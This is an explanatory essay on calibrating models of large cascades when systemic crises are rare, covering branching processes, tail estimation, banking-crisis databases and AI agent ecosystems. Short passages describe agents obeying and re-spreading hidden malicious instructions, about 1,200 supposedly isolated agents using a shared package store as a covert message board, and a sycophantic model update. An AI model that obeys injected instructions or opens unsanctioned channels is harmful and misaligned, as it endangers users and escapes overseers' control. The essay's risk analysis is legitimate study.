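# Calibrating models of large cascades when systemic crises are rare

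## Cascades, systemic crises and what it means to calibrate a model

A cascade is a chain of failures in which each failure can cause further ones. In a power grid, a line that trips shifts its load onto other lines, some of which then trip too. A bank that defaults imposes losses on the banks that lent to it. Cascades also occur in software, where an AI agent (a program built on a language model that plans and acts with little supervision) can pick up an error from another agent's work and pass it on. The size of a cascade is the number of units that fail, or the total loss. Most cascades stay small. A systemic crisis is a cascade large enough to impair the system as a whole, not just some of its members, such as the 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America.

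People who run or supervise such systems use mathematical models to estimate how likely a very large cascade is. The estimate depends on the model's parameters, which are numbers the modeller has to set. Calibration means choosing them so that the model's output agrees with observations. This is hard because some of the most important values can be inferred mainly from systemic crises, which are rare. There has been no such crisis in AI agent ecosystems, which are large populations of agents that different parties run and that affect one another through messages, shared resources or markets. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) found in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that anomalies among many interacting agents had so far neither lasted long nor caused catastrophic losses. The report's lead author works for a company that insures AI agents.

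### How a cascade grows

The standard model is the branching process, which mathematicians also use for family trees. One unit fails. It directly causes some random number of further failures, each of those does the same, and so on. The average number of further failures that one failure directly causes is the branching ratio, R. If R is 0.5, the first failure causes half a failure on average in the next step and a quarter (0.5 × 0.5) in the step after that. The expected size of the whole cascade, first failure included, is

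1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

The sum is finite only while R is below 1. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (Russo, 2026) gives the resulting sizes as 2 failures at R = 0.5, 10 at R = 0.9 and 100 at R = 0.99. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 may take only a slight change in how the units behave, but it multiplies the expected damage by ten.

These are averages over cascades of very different sizes. Suppose the number of further failures each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent rare events. At R = 0.9, about 41% of cascades end with the first failure. Fewer than 2% reach a hundred failures, but they account for about a third of the average of ten.

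When R is above 1, a cascade can grow to the size of the system, but it may also stop early. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a fleet of AI agents that can compromise one another. It uses a classical result for random networks, in which the share S of the fleet that a large outbreak reaches solves S = 1 − e^(−RS). At R = 1.5, S is about 58%. The chance that one random initial failure sets off such an outbreak is also 58%, so about four in ten initial failures die out early. A single cascade that stopped early is therefore weak evidence that R is below 1.

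R depends on how many units a failure could reach next and how often it crosses to them. Russo's model concerns faults that spread among proposed changes to a program's code. A link joins two changes that are open at the same time and touch the same file. In this model R = qκ, where q is the probability that a fault crosses a link and κ is the average number of onward links from a change that a fault has just reached. κ can be much larger than the average number of links per change, because a fault that travels along links tends to reach well-connected changes. In one of Russo's examples, a large rewrite overlaps with nine other changes, which do not overlap with one another. The average change has 1.8 links, but κ is 4, and in a large random network with the same proportions R reaches 1 at q = 25%. Using the average number of links instead of κ would put that threshold at 56%.

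### The tail

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers the rare, largest events. Modellers describe it with the exceedance probability, the probability that a loss is larger than a stated size. For power grids, *Robustness of Power-law Behavior in Cascading Failure Models* (2016) treats this as the probability that more than k lines fail. To interpret an exceedance probability, one must know whether it applies per event or per year. If a grid has 20 cascades a year and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of passing some size, the exceedance probability is 0.05% per event and about 1% per year.

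In many systems the exceedance probability, P(loss > x), is proportional to x^(−α), at least for large x. The exponent α is the tail index, and a lower index means more frequent extremes. If a loss above $1 billion has a probability of 1% a year, a tail index of 2 gives a loss above $10 billion a probability of 0.01% a year, or once in 10,000 years on average. A tail index of 1 gives it a probability of 0.1%, or once in 1,000 years. Two modellers could therefore agree about the frequency of billion-dollar losses and still differ tenfold on the larger event. Under an exponential tail, in which every further billion divides the probability by 100, the probability of the larger event would be 10^(−20) a year, which is effectively zero.

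Blackout sizes in North America have a heavy, power-law tail, and the branching process offers one explanation. When R = 1, cascade sizes follow a power law with a tail index of 1/2, so a cascade ten times as large is only about three times as rare. *Distribution of blackouts in the power grid* (2020) explains that when R is below 1, the power law holds only up to a cutoff, beyond which larger cascades quickly become very rare. The cutoff grows without limit as R approaches 1, so a small error in R can cause a large error in the estimated probability of very large cascades.

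### Common shocks and contagion

Many units can also fail together because of a common shock, a single cause that makes them all fail without one failure causing another. For example, a slump in house prices can ruin several mortgage lenders in the same month. In contagion, failure passes from one unit to another, as when a fraud sinks one bank and its default sinks a bank that had lent to it.

OpenAI's 2025 update of GPT-4o comes close to a pure common shock for AI agents that share a model. The update made the model more agreeable, many users found it sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew the update a week later. As Trout and colleagues point out, a flaw of this kind can quickly reach every application built on the provider's model, and the agents don't need to communicate with each other for this to happen. In contagion, by contrast, an agent would read a malicious instruction hidden in a document,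 obey it, and write the same instruction into messages that other agents read. By July 2026, researchers had demonstrated such self-spreading instructions only as proofs of concept.

The number of failures does not show which of the two mechanisms caused them. If a hundred agents fail within an hour, a modeller who assumes contagion from a single origin will infer an R near 0.99, but the true R may be zero if a faulty update hit all hundred. Russo's account implies that the mechanisms can be tested for after the event by repairing the origin. Failures that only depended on the origin will then disappear, while a fault that other agents have built into their own work will remain.

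The distinction is also a major factor in deciding whether to charge the costs to the community at large or to the individual agents, according to *Systemic Risk with Exchangeable Contagion* (2015). Whether pooling helps depends on the distinction too. In a simple case of Nagaraj and Lee's result, a shared fault has a 1% probability of striking each year and costs every agent 100 units, while all other losses are negligible. The expected loss is 1 unit per agent. The average over the worst 5% of years is 20 units per agent, and adding agents does not lower it. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made a similar point in The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, saying that insurers could handle one loss of $400 million but not 1,000 or 10,000 correlated claims from a single AI provider's error.

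A modeller can seldom leave out either correlated assets or contagion. *Risk Assessment for Banking Systems* (Elsinger, Lehar and Summer, 2006) applied a network model to data on all Austrian banks and found that correlation between the banks' assets was a larger source of systemic risk than contagion. Contagion was rare but could wipe out a major part of the banking system.

### What a cascade model needs

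A cascade model needs values for five parameters: how often triggers occur, how large they are, how easily failure spreads, how much loss grows at each step, and how strongly units share a cause. Two classical models of banking show where these values are used. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) calculates what each firm can pay when all firms in a clearing system settle their debts simultaneously. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) follows defaults from bank to bank, which makes the parameters easier to see.

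Gai and Kapadia simulate 1,000 identical banks with random links. Each bank has 100 units of assets, of which 20 are loans to other banks and 80 are assets outside the banking system, such as mortgages. Its capital buffer, the loss it can bear before it fails, is 4. One bank loses all its outside assets and defaults, and its lenders recover nothing. A lender that has spread its 20 units evenly over j borrowers loses 20/j, which is more than its buffer if it has four borrowers or fewer. Gai and Kapadia call such banks vulnerable. R is the average number of vulnerable lenders that would fail as a direct result of a vulnerable bank's default. Once R passes 1, a single default can spread through the system.

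Gai and Kapadia simulated 1,000 random networks for each average number of links per bank and counted a run as systemic when more than 5% of the banks failed. With three to four links per bank, contagion broke out in about 80% of runs. With more than eight, it broke out in at most five runs in 1,000, but when it did, every bank failed. Someone who watched a hundred banks fail in such a system, one at a time, would more likely than not see no contagion. In the later version of *Contagion in financial networks* (2010), Gai and Kapadia concluded that nobody should have taken the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks before 2007 as a reliable guide to its future robustness.

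| Parameter | In the bank model | Source of the value | When it can be observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often triggers occur | Outside the model; each run starts with a failed bank | None | Small triggers on ordinary days, the largest only in crises |
| How large triggers are | Loss of all outside assets at one bank | Assumption | Small triggers on ordinary days, the largest only in crises |
| How readily failure passes on | Links between banks; size of each loan against the lender's buffer | Accounts for the buffer, published data for the interbank share; links varied by hand | Exposures on ordinary days, behaviour under stress only in crises |
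| How much loss grows at each step | Recovery on loans; fall in asset prices when failed banks sell | Assumption | Mainly in crises |
| How strongly units share a cause | General erosion of all banks' buffers | Buffers varied by hand | Shared holdings and suppliers on ordinary days, joint failure only when the cause strikes |

Triggers are the easiest part to calibrate. Operators constantly log small failures, and the rate and size of these failures are identifiable, meaning that enough data of the available kind would determine them. However, the logs contain too little data on the largest triggers.

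The spread of failures can be partly observed without a crisis. For power grids, *Estimating the Propagation of Interdependent Cascading Outages with Multi-Type Branching Processes* (2014) found that a comparatively small data set is enough to estimate the branching parameters. For AI agents, *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted rates of spread and recovery to errors in small groups, and *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) used single agents' measured responses to predict the relative strength of propagation. But records often supply only one of the two quantities needed to calculate R. For code repositories, Russo could compute κ, and from it the value of q at which R reaches 1, but not their actual q.

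Some links are missing from the records. Even regulators often could not observe exposures between individual banks in enough detail, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Asset Commonality in US Banks and Financial Stability* (2019). Software version histories can also miss links, such as the channel in a July 2026 incident that Russo recounts. Roughly 1,200 AI agents, meant to run in isolation, used a shared store of software packages as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

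Known links can also behave differently under stress. In Gai and Kapadia's model, a bank that survives one borrower's default can fail after a second, but this matters only once many banks have already failed. Nagaraj and Lee prove that agents that defer more to one another under stress would suffer together even if they shared no model. They call the premise that deference rises under stress a conjecture, because no experiment has yet tested it.

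The growth of losses is even harder to observe in advance. On an ordinary day, one seller barely moves the price, so nobody learns what a forced sale of a tenth of all assets would do. Gai and Kapadia assume that such a sale would lower the price by 10%. They add that real prices would probably drop before any bank defaulted, so their model is likely to understate the effect. More data from ordinary days would not help, because those days include no forced sales on that scale.

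Dependence on shared causes is easier to measure than its consequences. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80% of deployments of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build agents. That share may overstate how many agents one flaw would disable, because providers run several model families with different weaknesses and most developers keep a backup with a competitor. However, *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on overlapping data may converge on similar strategies without coordination, and a list of suppliers would miss some of that dependence.

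### Estimates, bounds and scenarios

Depending on which of these values are known, a modeller can offer either a bound or a point estimate with an interval. A point estimate with an interval is a best guess with a range around it, such as a 1% chance per year of a loss above $10 billion, with a range from 0.2% to 4%. A bound is a limit that a quantity does not exceed if stated assumptions hold, and it comes without a best guess. For example, if an operator divides a fleet of agents into ten equal groups that cannot reach one another, a failure that starts in one group can take down at most a tenth of the fleet, whatever R is. Nagaraj and Lee derive a cap like this and caution that it fails if an attacker strikes several groups at once.

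A scenario is a description of a course of events and its consequences, with or without a probability. Trout and colleagues describe a catastrophe with about $100 billion in direct damage that could erase several trillion dollars of output if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover. The trade journalist Mark Rosanes rightly labelled the $100 billion a risk scenario, not a forecast, in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*.

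Regulators set bank capital using an estimate from far out in the tail of the loss distribution. Nagaraj and Lee explain that the Basel formula for credit risk bases capital on the 99.9th percentile, the loss that has a 0.1% chance of being exceeded in a year. Supervisors also run stress tests, which check whether a bank would survive a severe but plausible recession and don't require an estimate of how likely that recession is.

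An insurer needs an expected loss to set a price and an estimate of losses in very bad years to stay solvent. Trout and colleagues want risk modellers to write AI catastrophe scenarios that include the 1-in-100-year or 1-in-250-year loss, which has a 1% or 0.4% chance of being exceeded in any year. A scenario only describes a course of events, so someone must also estimate its frequency. Meanwhile, insurers rely on exclusions, for instance for large outages at model providers, and on policy limits in the tens of millions of dollars. A policy limit caps what the insurer pays under one contract, even if nobody knows how likely extreme losses are.

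Developers can decide whether to deploy without a precise estimate of the probability of an irreversible event if they have an upper bound on it. Nagaraj and Lee's condition is that this probability must not exceed a tolerance ε that the deployer has chosen. A sound upper bound below ε is enough to show that the condition is met, but a best guess below ε is not if its uncertainty interval extends far above ε.

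Nagaraj and Lee call the numbers in their models illustrative and say the central open problem is calibrating the models to data from real deployments and markets. One underlying question is how much we can learn from a few past crises about the probability of a very large cascade, even if we also use small cascades and extreme-value statistics, which deals with rare, large events. Another is whether anyone can calibrate a model of an AI agent ecosystem from measurements of its parts when the ecosystem has never had a systemic crisis, or can only bound the risk and explore it through scenarios.

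## How few independent crises the historical record contains

Banking has one of the longest records of systemic crises, and economists have compiled it into several databases. A modeller could calibrate to this record as a statistical sample, but many of its hundreds of entries describe the same few episodes in different countries, and the older ones come from banking systems that no longer exist.

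### What the databases count

*Systemic Banking Crises Database* (Laeven and Valencia, 2026) lists 164 banking crises that began between 1970 and 2025, including some borderline cases. The criteria are significant distress in the banking system, such as runs or large losses, and significant government intervention. Intervention is significant if the government took at least three of six measures, including nationalisations, broad guarantees, and emergency lending above 5% of deposits and foreign liabilities. Severe distress is enough by itself, for instance if banks holding a fifth of the system's assets close.

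Reinhart and Rogoff (2011), in *From Financial Crash to Debt Crisis*, find 290 banking crises in 70 countries since 1800. Figures for bad loans or bank share prices are scarce for much of that period, so they date crises by events. A crisis begins when a run leads to the closure, merger or public takeover of at least one bank. If there is no run, it begins when the failure or rescue of an important bank starts a string of others.

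NBER's *Jordà-Schularick-Taylor Macrohistory* page describes a third database, with yearly figures for 17 advanced economies since 1870. Sufi and Taylor (2021), in *Financial crises*, count 90 crises in it up to 2016. Alan Taylor also helped compile the database. It leaves out banking crises during wars, when governments often control the financial system.

Baron, Verner and Xiong (2020), in *Banking Crises without Panics*, collected bank share prices for 46 countries from old newspapers and other sources to identify crises less subjectively. They count an episode as a crisis if bank shares fell by 30% and many banks failed, or if creditors panicked. Baron and Dieckelmann (2019), in *Historical Banking Crises*, built on their list of crises to record causes and policy responses in 47 countries.

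| Database | Period | Countries | Crises | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laeven and Valencia | 1970–2025 | Worldwide | 164 | Distress plus government intervention |
| Reinhart and Rogoff | 1800–2009 | 70 | 290 | Runs, closures and rescues |
| Jordà, Schularick and Taylor | 1870–2016 | 17 | 90 | Narrative evidence of system-wide distress, outside wars |
| Baron and colleagues | 1870–2016 | 46 | 108 in the advanced economies that Sufi and Taylor compare | Bank share prices, failures and panics |

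For the same 17 countries, Reinhart and Rogoff list 102 crises and Jordà, Schularick and Taylor list 90. An older list by Michael Bordo and colleagues, which stops in 1997, has 69. These are 4.3%, 3.6% and 3.4% of country-years (one country observed for one year), so the lists seem to agree fairly well on frequency. They agree less about which events were crises. Sufi and Taylor found that a third of Reinhart and Rogoff's crises had no counterpart in the Jordà, Schularick and Taylor list within two years. For the period since 1970, in a wider group of countries, about half had no counterpart in Laeven and Valencia's list.

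Some of these entries are plain errors. Reinhart and Rogoff's list has a German crisis in 1977, but Baron and colleagues found no sign of unusual trouble in newspapers of the time, and German bank shares had fallen by only 12%. An Italian crisis of 1935 passed from one list to the next through three publications, although Italy's banking crisis had broken out in 1930 and was largely over by 1935. Agreement between two lists is therefore weak confirmation when the compilers of one relied on the other. Baron and colleagues removed 53 episodes and added 27. Some of the additions were too recent for the older lists, and others had been forgotten, such as a wave of bank runs in Japan in 1922. Reinhart and Rogoff later used a stricter selection of 100 systemic crises in *Recovery from Financial Crises*.

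The number of crises also depends on how severe financial distress must be to count as one. Sufi and Taylor describe a scale by Christina and David Romer that rates distress from 0 to 15 in 24 advanced countries between 1967 and 2012. Of 2,183 country-years, 248 (11%) show some distress. Only 61 (3%) reach level 7, which is roughly where the usual lists start to count an episode as a crisis.

Credit Suisse held 14% of Swiss banking assets when it failed in March 2023. Laeven and Valencia do not count this as a systemic crisis, in part because the central bank's emergency lending came to 4.5% of the banking system's liabilities, just below their 5% threshold. They acknowledge that their thresholds rest on judgement. The authorities' rescue of the bank creates a larger problem for calibrating cascade models, because nobody observed how large the cascade would have become without it. Laeven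 and Valencia think the quick rescue avoided potentially significant spillovers. If they are right, the record contains a small event where there might have been a large one.

### Why country counts overstate the evidence

Of the 164 crises in Laeven and Valencia's table, 24 began in 2007 or 2008, six of them borderline. Another 49 began between 1991 and 1995, a period that includes the Mexican crisis of 1994 and the aftermath of the Soviet Union's breakup. These seven years account for 45% of the crises in the table.

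Laeven and Valencia give three reasons why banking crises rarely stay within one country: common shocks, contagion between similar countries, and losses on cross-border loans. The fall in oil prices that began in late 2014 was a common shock that damaged banks in Angola, Azerbaijan and Chad. Reinhart and Rogoff found that crises in the financial centres, Britain and the United States, helped to predict crises elsewhere, in data starting from 1824, 1900 or 1946.

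Statisticians express the cost of such dependence as an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry as much information as the dependent ones at hand. Suppose that n countries suffer a crisis in the same episode, that their losses all have variance σ², and that the losses of any two countries have correlation ρ. The variance of the average loss is then

σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

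With m independent losses it would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For the 24 crises of 2007–08 and a correlation ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size is 24/12.5, or about 1.9. The 24 countries provide about as much information about the average loss in a crisis as two unrelated countries would. Adding more countries would hardly help, because the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 here.

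The value of 0.5 is only an illustration. If each country's loss is the sum of a part common to the whole episode and a part specific to that country, ρ is the common part's share of the variance. For 2007–08 it is clearly below 1, since Laeven and Valencia estimate that over four years Switzerland lost no output and Ireland lost 108% of a year's GDP. With a ρ of 0.1 the 24 crises would count as about seven independent ones, and with 0.9 as barely more than one. Estimating ρ well would take many separate episodes, which the record lacks.

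Dependence is less of a problem for comparisons within an episode. Subtracting Germany's loss from Ireland's removes the part common to both and leaves the difference to be explained. Country data can therefore show which features of a banking system make it vulnerable to a worldwide shock. They are much less useful for estimating how often such shocks occur, since for that purpose 2007–08 is one event.

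Global crises are few, and researchers disagree about which ones to count. Reinhart and Rogoff name five years since 1880 in which at least a quarter of the advanced economies entered a banking crisis: 1893, 1907, 1914, 1931 and 2008. According to Bordo and Meissner's *Fiscal and Financial Crises* (2016), Michael Bordo and John Landon-Lane also identified five global crises, but theirs are 1890–91, 1914, 1929–30, 1980–81 and 2007–08.

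Five events in the 131 years from 1880 to 2010 average one every 26 years. If such crises arrive at random at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from one in 81 years to one in 11. With 290 independent crises, the rate would be known to within about 12%. A supervisor concerned with the failure of the whole system, rather than of one country's banks, has only the five events to estimate from, however many crises the database lists.

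### Older crises describe other systems

Both calculations assume that the process behind the crises stayed the same, but banking changed. Bordo and Meissner describe the typical nineteenth-century crisis as a panic, in which depositors tried to turn their deposits into cash all at once. Central banks then learned to lend to solvent banks during a run, and the last panic led by depositors came in 1866 in Britain, 1873 in Germany and 1882 in France. In the United States, panics stopped only after 1933, with the introduction of deposit insurance. Most later crises were slower, with a large part of the banking system becoming insolvent and the government paying to repair it.

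In a cascade model, deposit insurance lowers the chance that one bank's failure causes a run on the next. It may also make the first failure more likely or more expensive. Bordo and Meissner point out that protected banks can grow and take on more risk because they expect a rescue. Deposit insurance could therefore make the largest cascades more or less likely, so a modeller cannot simply scale down the frequencies from before it was introduced.

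The way crises start may also have changed. Since the Second World War, bank shares have tended to fall before other shares in advanced-economy crises. Before the war, other shares often fell first. Baron and colleagues suggest that the older crises may have begun in the wider economy, while recent ones tend to begin with banks' losses in one sector, such as property.

The rules changed again after 2008. Regulators required banks to build up capital and liquid assets in good times, which they could draw on in bad ones. Laeven and Valencia credit these reforms, together with unprecedented government support, for the absence of a wave of banking crises during the COVID-19 pandemic. Technology had changed too, and on 9 March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits, in one day. No earlier crisis shows how a run at that speed would spread if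 the authorities held back.

Goodhart's law, which Bordo and Meissner cite, gives a reason to expect this pattern to continue. It holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once policymakers use it for control. If regulators act on the warning signs of the last crisis, those signs become less informative, and the next crisis may have a different source.

The more crises cluster across countries, the weaker the record's evidence that the system changed. Sufi and Taylor report that recessions with a financial crisis began in 6% of country-years in advanced economies before 1914, 5% between the wars, none from 1946 to 1972, and 3% from 1973 to 2008. The figure for the whole period is 4%. Seventeen countries over the 27 quiet years make 459 country-years. If each had an independent 4% chance of a crisis, the probability of seeing none would be less than one in ten million, and we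 could rule out a constant rate. If crises instead came only in worldwide waves, at a rate of five in 131 years, the chance of 27 years without a wave would be about 35%, and the calm would not show that the rate had changed. The actual degree of clustering lies between these extremes, because many crises hit single countries. The calm does suggest that tight post-war regulation made a difference, but the evidence is far weaker than 459 independent observations would provide.

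### A long sample or a relevant one

Reinhart and Rogoff complain that many studies of crises use data that go back only to 1980, although the underlying cycle can last half a century or more. They also accept that two centuries of data inevitably contain much structural change, so they repeat their tests on shorter periods.

Suppose that a worldwide crisis now has a 2% chance per year. The present system has 50 years of records, which contain one crisis on average. Another 100 years of records come from an older system with a different rate. A modeller can estimate the current rate from the recent 50 years alone, or by dividing the number of crises in all 150 years by 150. The table gives the typical error of each estimate in percentage points, measured as root-mean-square error, which combines bias and chance.

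| Yearly rate in the older system | Error with 50 recent years | Error with all 150 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 4% | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 6% | 2.0 | 3.2 |

The recent sample is so small that the typical error in a crisis rate estimated from it is as large as the rate itself. Adding the old data reduces the error if the older system was less than twice as prone to crises as the present one, and increases it if the older system was more prone than that. So there is a good case for using old crises even when they are known to be somewhat misleading. But the modeller has to judge which row of the table applies, and one recent crisis is not enough to tell whether the old rate was 1.5 or 3 times the present one.

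### The case for pooling countries

The economist Robert Barro's *Rare Disasters and Asset Markets in the Twentieth Century* (2006) is the best-known attempt to enlarge the sample by pooling countries. Barro wanted to explain why shares have earned so much more than safe bonds. Fear of rare economic disasters could be the reason, but a single country has too few of them to measure the risk. He therefore combined data from 35 countries over a hundred years and found 60 falls in GDP per person of at least 15% from peak to trough, with an average fall of 29%. Sixty disasters in 3,500 country-years give a probability of 1.7% per year.

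Barro and José Ursúa went back further in *Macroeconomic Crises since 1870* (2008) and lowered the threshold to 10%. They found 152 disasters in GDP and 95 in consumption, with a probability of about 3.5% per year and an average size of 21–22%. That was enough data for Barro and Tao Jin to estimate the tail in *On the Size Distribution of Macroeconomic Disasters* (2011). A country cannot lose more than 100% of its output, so they used the ratio of output before the disaster to output after it. They estimated a tail index of around 4 for this ratio, which makes a fall by three-quarters (a ratio of 4) 2⁴ = 16 times rarer than a fall by half (a ratio of 2).

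Pooling countries enlarges the sample and also helps analysts avoid mistaking luck for safety. An analyst will make that mistake if they study only a country that escaped the worst, chosen because it has good data and a large stock market. Other countries' disasters show what could have happened there. Reinhart and Rogoff's finding that banking crises have been about as frequent in advanced economies as in emerging ones lends this some support.

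Pooling countries and eras assumes that they are draws from one distribution, and confidence in the result depends on those draws being roughly independent. They are not, because Barro's disasters cluster around the two world wars and the Great Depression. If, for simplicity, we treat the 60 disasters as four independent waves of 15, the 95% interval around the 1.7% estimate runs from about 0.5% to 4.4%, compared with 1.3% to 2.2% for 60 independent events.

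Barro helped correct this problem in *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (2013), written with Emi Nakamura, Jón Steinsson and Ursúa. Their model allows disasters to strike many countries together, unfold over several years and be followed by recoveries. They estimated that about half of the fall in consumption was later reversed. Modeling the dependence properly makes the estimates more trustworthy, but the historical record still contains few world wars and depressions to learn from.

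It is harder to tell whether all countries face the same distribution of crisis severity. In Laeven and Valencia's data, the median output loss is 32% of a year's GDP in high-income countries and 11% in the others, while the median peak share of bad loans is 11% in high-income countries and 30% in the others. These gaps suggest different distributions, but many of the high-income crises date from 2007–08, so the gaps may reflect one unusual episode as much as a lasting difference between rich and poor countries.

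David Backus, Mikhail Chernov and Ian Martin tested the pooled estimate against market prices in *Disasters Implied by Equity Index Options* (2011). Some options on American shares pay out when the market crashes, so their prices depend partly on how likely investors think a crash is. The prices implied smaller probabilities of extreme outcomes than the international data did. This may mean that the United States is safer than the average country in the pool. Sang Byung Seo and Jessica Wachter replied in *Option Prices in a Model with Stochastic Disaster Risk* (2019) that option prices and the international data agree if the model keeps the pooled disaster sizes but lets the probability of disaster vary over time instead of holding it constant.

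Sufi and Taylor reject the constant probability too, at least for financial crises. They conclude that the evidence favours a risk that depends on the state of the economy, because crises tend to follow booms in credit and asset prices. They associate the alternative view, that crises are random draws, with Barro's basic model. The pooled estimate of 1.7% may still be right as an average over good and bad states. That average would be enough for a question about the next century, but an insurer setting next year's price needs an estimate that reflects the current state.

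Barro's pool of disasters is also a poor fit for cascade models because it includes invasions and wartime destruction as well as bank failures. A country whose factories have been bombed has suffered a large loss, but not necessarily a cascade. A tail index estimated from this pool describes how large economic losses from all causes can get. A modeller cannot infer the branching ratio of a banking system from it, and a reform that halved contagion between banks might leave the index almost unchanged.

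Partial pooling is a compromise between pooling all the data and pooling none. Each era or country has its own crisis rate, and these rates come from a common distribution. The estimate for one era then also draws on data from the others, and does so more heavily if the rates appear to vary little between eras. This suits the problem well, but Sufi and Taylor's comparison has only four eras, one of them without a single crisis, so the amount of pooling will depend heavily on the modeller's prior assumption about that variation.

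## What extreme-value statistics can extract from a handful of events

Extreme-value statistics estimates the probability of events larger than any on record. Hydrologists use it to decide how high to build flood defences, and banks and insurers use it to estimate the risk of large losses. It needs only a list of past losses and the assumption that the tail of the loss distribution keeps the same mathematical form beyond the largest of them, not a model of how one failure causes the next. It also gives a margin of error, so we can calculate how precisely ten or a hundred past crises let us estimate the probability of a much larger one.

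### The theorem behind the extrapolation

Suppose a modeller keeps only the losses above a high threshold u and notes by how much each one exceeds it. In the mid-1970s James Pickands, and independently August Balkema and Laurens de Haan, proved that such excesses approximately follow one family of distributions, almost regardless of how ordinary losses behave. This family is the generalized Pareto distribution. Hoffmann and Börner (2019), in *Tail models and the statistical limit of accuracy in risk assessment*, write it with a scale σ and a shape ξ. For a loss X, the probability that the excess is larger than y, given that X is above the threshold, is

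P(X − u > y | X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ).

If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with tail index α = 1/ξ. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes the exponential e^(−y/σ). If ξ is negative, losses cannot exceed u + σ/|ξ|. The modeller therefore has to estimate two numbers, ξ and σ, instead of an unknown curve.

The theorem holds only if the tail is regular enough for the largest values, suitably rescaled, to approach a fixed distribution as the sample grows. For heavy tails this means that P(X > x) = x^(−α)ℓ(x), where ℓ is a function, such as a logarithm, that changes so slowly that ℓ(tx)/ℓ(t) approaches 1 as t grows. Nearly all the continuous distributions in common use meet this condition, but some distributions of counts, such as the Poisson, do not. The approximation becomes exact only as the threshold approaches the upper end of the distribution, and the theorem gives no way to tell how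 high a threshold is high enough.

Estimating ξ and σ from data also requires assuming that the losses are independent draws from the same distribution. Hoffmann and Börner state this assumption explicitly and call the result the best of all imaginable cases. Banking crises violate both parts of the assumption, because they cluster across countries and banking systems have changed. The margins of error below are therefore the smallest a modeller could hope for.

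### From a list of losses to an exceedance probability

Suppose an operator has logged 1,000 losses in five years. The operator first chooses a threshold, say $1 million, which 50 of the losses exceed. It then subtracts $1 million from each of the 50 and uses maximum likelihood to find the values of ξ and σ that make these excesses most probable. The result might be ξ = 0.5, which is a tail index of 2, and σ = $1 million.

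The last step is to multiply the formula for the excesses by the share of losses above the threshold. With n losses in total and k above the threshold,

P(X > x) ≈ (k/n) (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

For a loss above $100 million, this gives a probability of 0.05 × 50.5^(−2), or about 0.002% per loss. At 200 losses a year, the chance of at least one loss that large is about 0.4% per year, although the operator has only five years of records.

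The formula also works in reverse. The loss that has exceedance probability p is

x = u + (σ/ξ)[(np/k)^(−ξ) − 1].

An exceedance probability of 0.1% per year corresponds to 0.0005% per loss here, and the formula gives $199 million.

These answers are very sensitive to ξ. The standard error of its maximum likelihood estimate is about (1 + ξ)/√k, or 0.21 with 50 excesses. If ξ were about one standard error higher, at 0.7, and σ stayed the same, the probability of a loss above $100 million would be 2.3% per year, or once in 43 years. If ξ were about one standard error lower, at 0.3, the probability would be 0.01% per year, or about once in 9,000 years.

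### What ten events reveal about the tail index

When the tail is close to a pure power law, modellers often use a simpler method that Bruce Hill published in 1975. Németh and Zempléni (2018), in *Regression estimator for the tail index*, describe it as still the most popular estimator for heavy tails. Put the losses in order, with X₁ the largest, and let the (k + 1)th largest serve as the threshold. Then

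1/α̂ = (1/k) [ln(X₁/X₍ₖ₊₁₎) + … + ln(Xₖ/X₍ₖ₊₁₎)],

where α̂ is the estimated tail index. In words, take the average logarithm of how many times larger than the threshold each extreme loss is, and invert it. (Németh and Zempléni use the term tail index for ξ, the inverse of α.)

The standard error of α̂ is approximately α/√k, where k is the number of extreme events, so adding more small losses to the data does not make the estimate more precise. If the estimate is 1.5 and there are ten extreme events, the standard error is 1.5/√10 = 0.47 and the 95% interval is 1.5 ± 0.93. The chance that a loss above the threshold is more than 100 times the threshold is 100^(−α), which is 1 in 1,000 at the central estimate. The table shows how much this chance varies across the interval.

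| Extreme events (k) | 95% interval for the tail index | Chance of exceeding 100 times the threshold | Ratio of highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 to 2.43 | 1 in 14 to 1 in 72,000 | About 5,000 |
| 100 | 1.21 to 1.79 | 1 in 260 to 1 in 3,900 | 15 |
| 1,000 | 1.41 to 1.59 | 1 in 650 to 1 in 1,500 | 2.4 |

The symmetric interval is a little crude at k = 10. For a pure power law, an exact interval runs from 0.72 to 2.56. This interval is shifted towards thinner tails, but the chance of the very large loss still varies across it by a factor of about 4,900.

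Reinhart and Rogoff count five worldwide banking crises since 1880. Using the smallest as the threshold would leave k = 4. If the estimated index were again 1.5, the exact interval would be 0.41 to 3.29, and the chance of a crisis 100 times the threshold would vary more than 500,000-fold across that interval. Barro and Jin used many more events to estimate an index of about 4 for economic disasters, but those events cluster in a few worldwide waves, and k should count independent events.

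One way to get a larger number of extreme events is to study something that happens daily. *The Estimation Risk in Extreme Systemic Risk Forecasts* (Hoga, 2023) uses 5,283 trading days of share data, from 2001 to 2021, for the eight American banks that regulators class as important to the global financial system. Hoga forecasts a bank's expected loss on a day so bad for the eight banks together that only one day in 1,000 is worse. Each forecast is based on the previous 1,000 days, of which 227 are treated as extreme. For a bank whose losses have a tail index of 4, Hoga's formula gives a 95% interval from about 16% below the forecast to 19% above it.

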